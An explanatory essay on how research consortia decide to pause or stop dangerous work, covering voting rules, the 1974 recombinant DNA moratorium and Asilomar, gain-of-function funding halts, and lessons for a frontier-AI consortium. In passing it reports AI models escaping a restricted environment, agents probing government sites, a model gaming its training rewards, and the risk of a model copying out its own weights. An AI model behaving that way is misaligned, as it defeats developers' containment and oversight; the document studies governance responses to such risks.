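# How multinational research consortia decide to stop dangerous research, and what a public frontier-AI consortium would need

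## What it takes for a joint research body to stop

A multinational research consortium is a research body or project that several states own, fund or govern together, with or without private partners. Examples include CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; and the International Space Station. Their founding documents determine who pays, who gets the results and, deliberately or by omission, how the members could stop work that some of them have come to think is dangerous.

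Governments and researchers are proposing, and in some cases founding, similar bodies for frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. In a private company, a chief executive can usually halt the work. A consortium has several owners, who may disagree about the danger and would lose different amounts by stopping. Much of the public evidence on halting AI training nonetheless comes from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both halted training in 2026 and published accounts of it. Other sciences have a longer record of stopping research, but few cases. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, described suspensions of biomedical research as almost unheard of and could name only one earlier case in the United States.

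### Pause, moratorium and abandonment

A pause is a stop meant to be temporary, with or without stated conditions for restarting. In January 2012 leading flu researchers called for a voluntary 60-day pause on work with mutant strains of the H5N1 bird flu virus, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A moratorium is a pause that somebody asks or orders a whole field, or a whole class of funders, to observe. The earlier American case that Grady named was a moratorium on some types of recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. It lasted from 1974 to 1976. Abandonment is a decision to give up a line of research with no plan to restart it.

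One decision can fall under two of these headings. In September 2026, OpenAI paused a programme, the training of its most capable models, after one of them escaped a restricted environment. It also abandoned that model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model would not resume training and that the company planned a fresh run in its place.

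The scale of a stop matters as much as its length. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The essay also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim that Lifland (2026) disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The two positions are consistent because Amodei accepted a pause of one run at one company but rejected a halt to the whole field. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

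A pause can also be the wrong tool. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical paper on pacing, sets three conditions for a useful pause. The pause must begin before the hazard passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough for safety work to protect the work that follows, and end before rivals catch up. In one of the paper's worked cases, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of learning, but the lead over rivals allows only 12. A short pause would not help a consortium in that position, which would have to give up its lead, accept a higher risk or reach an agreement with its rivals.

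### Who can stop the work

The scientists can refuse to continue without anyone's permission, but their decision binds only those who agree to it, and a colleague elsewhere may carry on.

A funder can withhold money from work it pays for, but it has no control over other work. Many funders schedule in advance when they will decide whether to continue funding. A hold point is a planned stage that work may not pass without explicit approval. A stage gate is a funder's hold point, where the next money or permission depends on stated criteria.

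The governing council, where the member states vote, can bind the whole consortium. Whether it does so depends on its voting rule.

The host state is the country where the joint facility stands, and its law may apply there. Its regulator may be able to stop the work without asking the council, as France's nuclear safety regulator can at ITER. A host-state order can also affect more people than it names. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A similar order at a multinational laboratory would bar most of the other members' scientists.

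A court can order a halt if someone with standing sues and the treaty does not give the consortium immunity. Perez judges that courts and agencies work best once harm is visible. They do much worse with catastrophes that unfold too quickly for anyone to build a legal record.

Finally, a member can leave. The exit clause in the treaty or contract sets the terms of withdrawal, including notice and debts. A departure ends the research only if the remaining members cannot replace the money, staff or equipment they lose. Even then, the work may continue for years if the notice period is long.

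### The five parts of a stopping rule

Any rule for stopping research has to answer five questions:

1. Who may act?
2. On what evidence?
3. By what vote?
4. What happens if nobody decides?
5. What must someone show before work restarts?

Perez asks similar questions about AI systems: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. A consortium must also settle its voting rule and what happens by default, because its members share the authority to stop. Existing law offers little to copy. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

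Giving everyone the power to stop research does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and got caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although it worked and they needed no permission to use it. He died ten days later. A rule that names a person on duty is safer than one that relies on whoever happens to be there.

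**On what evidence.** In 2014 the US government told researchers to stop experiments that they "reasonably anticipated" would make certain viruses more dangerous. Scientific American reported at the time that some of those researchers could not tell what the phrase covered, and that officials proposed to settle it grant by grant. A threshold fixed in advance is clearer, but it still leaves room for argument. OpenAI's internal safety policy defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had committed the company to pausing a model's development at that level. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached it. The company paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments,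 but Perez notes that development continued. A usable rule therefore has to fix both the threshold and exactly which activities cease when a model crosses it. It should also say who carries the burden of proof, because work stops much earlier if developers must rule out that a model has crossed the threshold than if someone must show that it has.

**What happens if nobody decides.** If the deciding body reaches no decision, the work either continues or stops by default. Members who prefer that outcome need only prolong the discussion. OpenAI's monitoring rules, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), make stopping the default. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

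In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed the same default for larger decisions. The proposal is for a project under the US government alone to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The project's board would have to approve each major stage by a supermajority, a share of the votes set well above half. Without that approval, the project would stay at its current stage.

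**What someone must show before work restarts.** A fixed date is the simplest condition and the weakest, because 60 days can pass without anything becoming safer. OpenAI gave two versions of a better condition in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a technical report in which the company promised to wait until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming", which means having testers attack the repaired system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a statement that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outside inspector could check whether the tests had taken place and what they found, but not whether the company was confident.

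The most demanding restart condition is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to present one to the board before training resumed, but concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A consortium that adopts a restart condition no one knows how to meet may end up abandoning the research without any member having voted to do so.

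### Five members, one vote

Suppose five states run a laboratory. A pays 45 per cent of the budget, B 20, C 15, D 10 and E 10. B, C and D want to stop an experiment, while A and E want to continue it. Each row of the table applies a different rule to these same positions.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority to stop | More than half of the members in favour | Stops, 3 to 2 |
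| Weighted majority to stop | More than half of the votes, counted by money paid | Continues, 45 to 55 |
| Majority to stop, with a veto for A | A majority, and no objection from A | Continues |
| Consensus to stop | No member objects | Continues |
| Unanimity to stop | All five vote in favour | Continues |
| Two-of-five rule to stop | Any two members in favour | Stops |
| Unanimity to continue | All five vote to go on | Stops |

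Weighted voting counts members' votes in proportion to money paid or some other measure, so three worried members can lose to one large contributor with a single ally. A veto lets one party block a decision alone. The two-of-five rule is a k-of-n rule, under which a decision passes once k of the n members support it.

Consensus and unanimity look alike in the table but differ in practice. Unanimity, in the strict form used here, requires every member to vote yes, while consensus requires only that nobody object. A doubtful member can therefore let a decision through by staying silent. This makes agreement easier to reach but harder to interpret, because a silent member may agree or may just not want to be the only one objecting.

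A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, but the effect of the veto depends on whether the vote is to stop or to continue. In a consortium of five, one member can keep an experiment running against the wishes of the other four if stopping requires unanimity, or shut it down against their wishes if continuing does. A treaty under which the council "decides by unanimity" therefore also needs to specify what happens to the experiment when the members disagree.

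The same reasoning applies to less extreme rules. If work needs the votes of m out of n members to continue, any n − m + 1 members can stop it by withholding support. Requiring four of five votes to continue the work is therefore the same as letting any two members stop it (5 − 4 + 1 = 2), as long as an abstention does not count as support. How much each rule changes the chance of stopping depends on how likely each member is to see the danger, and must be calculated separately.

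### Stopping a training run

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the computation gradually adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of it. Researchers track progress by the loss, which measures how well the model compresses the information in text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. At this stage models learn skills such as solving scientific problems, writing code and behaving as helpful assistants.

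Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a stopping rule based on that loss alone would not detect abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Hold points placed only before pretraining would miss them too.

During a training run, engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, often called checkpoints, from which training can resume. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February 2026 that a model in reinforcement learning had begun to game its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the tasks that had taught it. Stopping a training run is gentler than stopping work in most industries. In a chemical plant, Perez observes, an abrupt shutdown can cause the very release it was meant to prevent. Interrupting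 a training run mostly means losing time and the work done since the last checkpoint.

Hastings-Woodhouse calls the technical process of pausing a single run "uncomplicated" and expects the delay to come from obtaining permission. But the technical step can also cause delay, as it did in OpenAI's incident of September 2026. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reported that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A competent team can pause a run, provided it has tested the mechanism and someone is watching.

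Deciding to stop is harder because the losses from stopping are certain, while the danger usually is not. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a situation in which every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each loses ground by slowing alone. A consortium faces the same rivals, and it must also settle its members' disagreements while they pay for idle computers.

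After a training run is halted, the model's saved states remain in storage, and anyone who obtains one and has enough computing power can continue training from it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could pose serious risks before training is complete, for instance by copying its own weights out of the developer's control, and cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without government help. Anthropic responded to such risks in 2026 by cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and by blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. In a consortium, the members themselves may also hold copies. A member that loses the vote could withdraw and resume the run at home, so an exit clause has to cover the saved states as well as the debts.

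## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They had no power over other laboratories, and no council vote or treaty backed their request. Many colleagues protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules. Grady's dates for the moratorium, 1974 to 1976, presumably include the sixteen months American officials took after the conference to write detailed guidelines.

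The technique depends on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA cut in the same way. With it, researchers can splice a gene from one species into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and then let a bacterium multiply the result. They usually chose *Escherichia coli*, which caused much of the worry because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

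### From one cancelled experiment to a public letter

The first experiment to be stopped was planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. In 1971 he intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. By the autumn Berg had postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account of what followed and draws on tape recordings and interviews. Fredrickson was not a neutral party, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its guidelines.

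In the summer of 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer reported that EcoRI could be used to splice together DNA of different origins. With only half a day of the meeting left, two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, the participants still present voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee, and they agreed to publish the letter.

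The Academy turned to Berg, who by then had a new reason to act because other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told Time, in *Doomsday*. In April 1974 Berg and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Berg remembered Norton Zinder saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

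They did so in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The letter asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** building plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it. This type also covered plasmids with combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics that did not exist in nature.
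- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other viral DNA, that can copy itself.

Researchers could join other animal DNA to plasmids, but only after they had "carefully weighed" the plan. The letter also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The deferral would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The second alternative mattered a great deal because, as Fredrickson notes, many of the answers about the hazards could come only from the deferred experiments. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might be abandoned.

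Even a short list of deferred experiments could be misunderstood. The version in *Nature* was missing a word, and Ephraim Anderson, who studied gut infections at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, read it as a ban on research he had pursued for years. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, stopped type 1 experiments already in progress and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

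### Who came to Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson's narrative mentions twelve foreign countries, but the participant list in its appendix covers fifteen, including the Soviet Union, Poland and Japan. None of the participants represented a government or an organisation. The organisers invited scientists who were doing or planning the research, along with experts on its hazards and a few lawyers, and Berg settled the final list. The reporters agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended.

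Three working groups had prepared proposals. The group on plasmids and bacterial viruses wanted an elaborate classification of experiments. James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and signed the 1974 letter, wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months. The animal-virus group proposed to resume work under existing cancer-laboratory rules. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, filed a minority report saying that researchers should first develop safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group issued a new text, with eight signatures, that accepted the need for these biological safeguards in experiments that put viral or animal DNA into bacteria.

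Sydney Brenner broke the deadlock by arguing that researchers could weaken the bacteria and plasmids so that they would not survive outside the laboratory, as well as sealing the laboratory itself. Some participants worked late into the night and had drafted a design for a safer carrier by morning.

On the third evening, three lawyers warned the scientists about negligence suits and government regulation. One suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson believes the session made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

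### The vote

That night the organising committee drafted a provisional statement. Every participant had a copy by 8.30 the next morning, and they had until noon to consider it. Nobody had settled a voting procedure in advance, and Berg preferred to find agreement informally. Brenner forced the first vote by proposing a sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. The meeting then argued through the draft section by section, voting on amendments in the same way.

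As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist whose work with Boyer had prompted the 1973 letter, objected that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. About four people voted against it. Fredrickson identifies three of them as Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg, who had warned that the proposals might become legislation. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky also remember voting no. Cohen and Watson had both signed the letter that started the moratorium, and Szybalski later sat on the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines.

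Under a strict consensus rule, those four or five objections would have blocked the statement, and it is hard to say what would have happened next. The 1974 letter implied that the experiments should stay deferred, but no one could have enforced that. David Baltimore had told the opening session that there was nobody else to turn to if the participants failed to agree. Berg could treat a large majority as sufficient because the statement was not binding.

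The participants also did not vote on the final text. The organisers redrafted it in light of the votes and later written comments, and the Academy approved it in May. The participants did not discuss the draft's section on how American institutions might monitor compliance that morning, and the organisers left it out of the published statement.

### What stayed off limits

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) released most of the deferred work but kept three kinds of experiment on hold. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists six kinds that the NIH barred in 1976. These included some experiments that Asilomar had released.

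| Experiment | 1974 letter | 1975 statement | 1976 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria toxin genes | Deferred | Deferred | Barred for highly potent toxins |
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Deferred | Allowed, with moderate or high containment for human pathogens | Barred where microbes are not known to acquire it naturally and it could make a drug less useful |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Deferred | Allowed, with moderate containment and weakened bacteria | Allowed under strict containment, except for more dangerous viruses |
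| Using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Deferred | Barred |
| Growing over 10 litres of culture that can make harmful products | No separate rule | Deferred | Barred, with possible exceptions for social benefit |
| Making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species | No separate rule | No separate rule | Barred |
| Releasing modified organisms into the environment | No separate rule | No separate rule | Barred |

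### Matching containment to risk

For all other experiments, the Asilomar statement replaced the moratorium with the principle that greater estimated risk requires stronger containment. It set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high, and advised researchers to start with strict containment and adjust it as knowledge improved. The NIH turned this into two scales. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated building or suite designed for maximum containment. P2 and P3 added safeguards such as safety cabinets and rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building.

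The biological scale applied to *E. coli*. EK1 meant the common laboratory strain K-12, which does not normally settle in the gut. EK2 meant a weakened version that laboratory tests had shown was very unlikely to pass on its inserted genes outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same result from tests in animals or people. Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a level on both scales, so that if one barrier failed, the other would still be in place.

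Suppose a researcher wants to clone a gene from a chicken:

1. Chicken DNA does not appear among the barred experiments, so the work may proceed under containment.
2. If the researcher cuts up all the chicken's DNA and inserts the mixture into bacteria (a "shotgun" experiment), unknown and possibly harmful genes may go in too. Singer's table for birds requires P3 and EK2.
3. If the researcher first purifies the fragment to 99 per cent and shows that it contains no harmful genes, either barrier may drop by one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
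4. Once the researcher has isolated a bacterial clone from the shotgun experiment, characterised it rigorously and shown that it is free of harmful genes, work on it may continue at P2 and EK1.

Experiments with monkey DNA would have needed P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3. Only the first pair was possible, because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval. But few laboratories had P4 facilities.

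The 1974 letter had left the chicken experiment to the researcher's judgment. Two years later, the same experiment required a P3 laboratory and a certified strain of bacteria. The containment rule allowed more than the moratorium had, but it also regulated experiments, like this one, that the moratorium had not covered.

### How a voluntary rule came to bind

As soon as the Asilomar conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The stricter guidelines replaced it on 23 June 1976 and took effect that day for the agency's own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The agency planned to send a copy to every grantee and contractor.

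NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. An applicant had to estimate the hazard, state the containment and certify that suitable facilities existed. The applicant's institution had to set up a biohazard committee. NIH reviewers then checked the applicant's judgment as part of the ordinary scientific review and referred disputes they could not resolve to the advisory committee. This made every grant application a stage gate. By January 1977 four other funders, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had told their grantees to follow the same rules. The rules did not cover privately funded research, and Singer could only anticipate that companies would comply voluntarily.

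Local and national politicians wanted more control over the research. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for its own moratorium in July 1976, and opponents of the research sought injunctions in court. Members of Congress drafted bills, which failed in 1977 and 1978. *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright's history, covers this failure under the heading "Derailing Legislation". Control of the research in the United States therefore continued to depend on who funded it.

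Other countries wrote their own rules. The NIH sent its guidelines to foreign embassies in Washington and briefed health organisations in Geneva, but it could not require anyone abroad to adopt them. Britain published a code in 1976, which Singer found similar to the NIH guidelines overall and somewhat stricter at the lower levels of physical containment. The British code did not prohibit any experiment outright, so in principle a British scientist with the right laboratory could perform experiments that were forbidden to American grantees.

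The guidelines required a review at least once a year. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth concluded that K-12 was unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen, one of the main fears until then. According to Fredrickson, the first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978. The strict initial restrictions thus lasted almost four years from Asilomar, far longer than the moratorium.

### Is Asilomar a good model?

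*Money and murder* calls Asilomar "a byword" for how scientists forged consensus on a difficult topic. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three ways of remembering it. Admirers see responsible self-government, some scientists see a needless disruption of their work, and other critics see an elite trying to escape regulation.

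The charge of needless disruption has some merit. Fredrickson noted fifteen years later that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. Containment may be part of the reason, but the Falmouth finding suggests that one of the main dangers was always small. Fredrickson rightly objects to judging the participants by what they could not have known. Even Berg had doubts. According to Distillations magazine, when asked in 1977 whether the decision had been right, he defended it for "that time and place" but did not know what he would answer "if I had to do it over again".

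The charge of elitism is partly right. The people who would benefit from resuming the research chose the participants and voted on the terms. On the third morning, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. Most of the known dissenters in the final vote had complained about restrictions or procedure, and none is on record as voting no because the rules were too weak. However, the participants did accept costly containment, and the NIH then held public meetings and made the rules stricter. They avoided a law that would have covered companies as well, because the bills in Congress failed.

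The organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow. According to the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), they excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, so the discussion dealt with "the means, not the ends". Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, made a similar complaint in 1975, according to the French campaign group Inf'OGM. Biological weapons were also off the agenda. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them, an assumption undermined by later revelations of violations. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in three and a half days. But the agreement guarded only against accidents, because someone who wanted to cause harm could choose a different strain instead of a weakened *E. coli*.

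Conditions were also unusually favourable for a moratorium. Only a handful of laboratories could do the work, and industry had little at stake, although Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, the year they signed the letter, and the conference participants included staff from Merck and General Electric. A short delay set everyone in the field back by roughly the same amount and gave no outsider the lead. The companies now racing to train frontier AI models would have to give up much more to join a similar moratorium.

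### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers invited a wider group, including students, regulators, artists and social scientists. Civil society groups still challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy in an open statement, as GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported.

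The meeting ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months participants drafted and revised 27 "entreaties", according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Each needed the endorsement of only 10 per cent of those attending. This lower threshold allowed the group to publish on many subjects, but an entreaty is much weaker evidence of agreement than the 1975 statement, which only four or five people voted against. One entreaty condemned biological weapons, the subject missing in 1975. The advocacy group Biosafety Now, in *Spineless again*, reported broad agreement on red lines around such weapons and around mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, but no consensus on AI.

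The entreaty on AI asks developers to build safeguards into biological AI tools and calls for screening that can detect harmful AI-designed molecules, including new ones. It also proposes "data access levels", modelled on biosafety levels, to sort AI models by the risk they pose, but warns that these would not be enough on their own. In the abstract *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg acknowledges that many of the proposed guardrails have yet to be developed or adequately evaluated.

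Containment is harder for software, as one case the participants discussed shows. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online.

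## Gain-of-function research: the 2012 pause, the 2014 funding halt and the 2025 order

After Asilomar, American biologists had to follow rules on how securely to contain their experiments. The rules still allowed them to study dangerous microbes, and by 2011 two research groups had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work in 2012, federal funders withheld new money for it in 2014, and the White House ordered it suspended in 2025.

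No multinational council voted on any of these stops. They matter to joint research because the NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. When it stops funding work, the laboratories it funds in other countries stop too, without having had a say in the decision.

### Where the line falls

Gain-of-function research changes an organism's genes so that it acquires a new trait or a stronger version of an old one. The dispute is about a much smaller set of experiments that could make a disease-causing microbe more dangerous to people. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic because they spread easily and cause severe disease.

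Others use the phrase more broadly. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied it to any change in a microbe's traits that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. That definition covered a project to protect African wildlife from Ebola with vaccines that spread from animal to animal, although the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach humans.

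American rules have drawn the line in several places:

| Rule | Work covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 pause | Experiments with mutant H5N1 bird flu | Researchers agree to wait |
| 2014 halt | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful | No new federal money; scientists asked to stop current work |
| 2017 framework | Proposals expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Extra review before funding |
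| 2024 policy | Enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, and other research open to misuse | Extra review |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin, if the work seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Federal funding suspended |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Federal funding banned |

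The seven outcomes are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making its hosts more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent.

A short list of viruses is easy to apply but misses every other microbe. Listing outcomes instead covers microbes that nobody has thought of yet, but it requires scientists to predict what an experiment will produce, which is often what they are running the experiment to find out.

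### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 1997, H5N1, a flu virus that mainly infects birds, passed directly from live poultry to people in Hong Kong. Earlier known human cases of bird flu had involved an intermediate animal such as a pig. The authorities emptied the territory's poultry markets and chicken farms to contain the virus. It did not spread from person to person, but nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

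To answer that question, two groups made versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human respiratory disease because their respiratory systems are similar to ours. The announcement of this result in 2011 set off the controversy. In January 2012 leading flu researchers called for the 60-day pause described earlier, which became a year-long moratorium, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

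As in 1974, the researchers doing the work stopped it themselves. They guessed that the discussion would need 60 days, but when that time was up they extended the pause, which lasted six times as long as planned. They resumed work in January 2013. On 21 February, the US government released two documents with new policies for research on certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

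The pause came too late to affect the experiments that had prompted it. The altered viruses and the knowledge of how to make them already existed. According to two of the publications that GAO reviewed, publishing such results creates a danger of its own, because someone with bad intentions could use them. Pausing follow-up work does not reduce that danger. To prevent the first experiment, someone has to review the proposal before the work begins, and that is usually the prospective funder.

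### What the research has been good for

The NIH defended its spending on these studies by arguing that they help scientists understand how microbes infect people, judge which new ones could cause a pandemic, and inform public health planning. GAO tested claims like these by reviewing publications and interviewing eight experts. Seven agreed that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, although one of the seven thought the advances were only incremental. The ferret experiments, for example, identified types of mutation that could let H5N1 spread through the air, which could help the people now monitoring the virus in American dairy herds for warning signs.

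The experts split four to four on medicines and vaccines. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Supporters count research that adds to a general understanding of a microbe, which someone may use years later to design a vaccine. Opponents count only research that developers used directly, and point out that the bird flu and bat coronavirus studies did not lead directly to any approved product. One sceptical expert added that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation discovered in a laboratory will ever arise in nature.

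There was much less disagreement about the risks. Seven of the eight experts said the research could lead to accidents or misuse, and the publications broadly agreed. None of the publications identified an outbreak or illness that had definitely resulted from the research. One expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals were both possible.

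GAO picked its experts partly for their range of views, so the counts cannot be used to infer what most specialists think. Still, the counts suggest that the claim about knowledge is better supported than the claim about vaccines. A funder who accepts both conclusions must still decide about a particular experiment. For that decision, asking whether a safer method could answer the same question is more useful than asking whether the whole field has been worthwhile.

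### The funding halt of 2014

In October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop funding new studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous while it reviewed the risks and benefits. It asked scientists already doing such work to halt voluntarily, according to the public radio station WRVO (2014). The power to stop research had moved from the researchers to their funder, though the government still relied on researchers' cooperation to halt work in progress.

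Unlike the 60-day pause, the 2014 funding halt was tied to a specific task. The NIH commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits, while the biosecurity board worked out which experiments needed extra oversight. A report published in 2016 summarised the study's results, and the government adopted a new system of review in 2017. The halt lasted about three years because the research could not resume until the analysts and officials had finished.

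The phrase "reasonably anticipated" had left some researchers unsure which projects the halt covered, and the officials who resolved such doubts worked for the agency that wanted to fund the research. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an informal committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal in mid-2016 for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. According to U.S. Right to Know, members raised the possibility that the work needed stricter scrutiny, but relied on assumptions instead of checking and let it go ahead. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on this subject, and its reading of the emails is hostile. But even a careful committee would have been in an awkward position, because it was judging whether its own employer should give up a project, and the laboratory was in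 another country.

### Four projects in seven years

The Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework replaced the general halt with case-by-case decisions about proposals. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) trace the framework to the ferret experiments. The NIH and other agencies were supposed to flag any grant application that might produce a new pandemic pathogen. A group from across the health department then weighed the risks and benefits and could recommend changes, extra safety measures or a refusal.

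By July 2025 the NIH had referred four projects to that group. The researchers changed three, or removed parts of them, to make them acceptable. The fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the reviewers proposed changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but found that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question.

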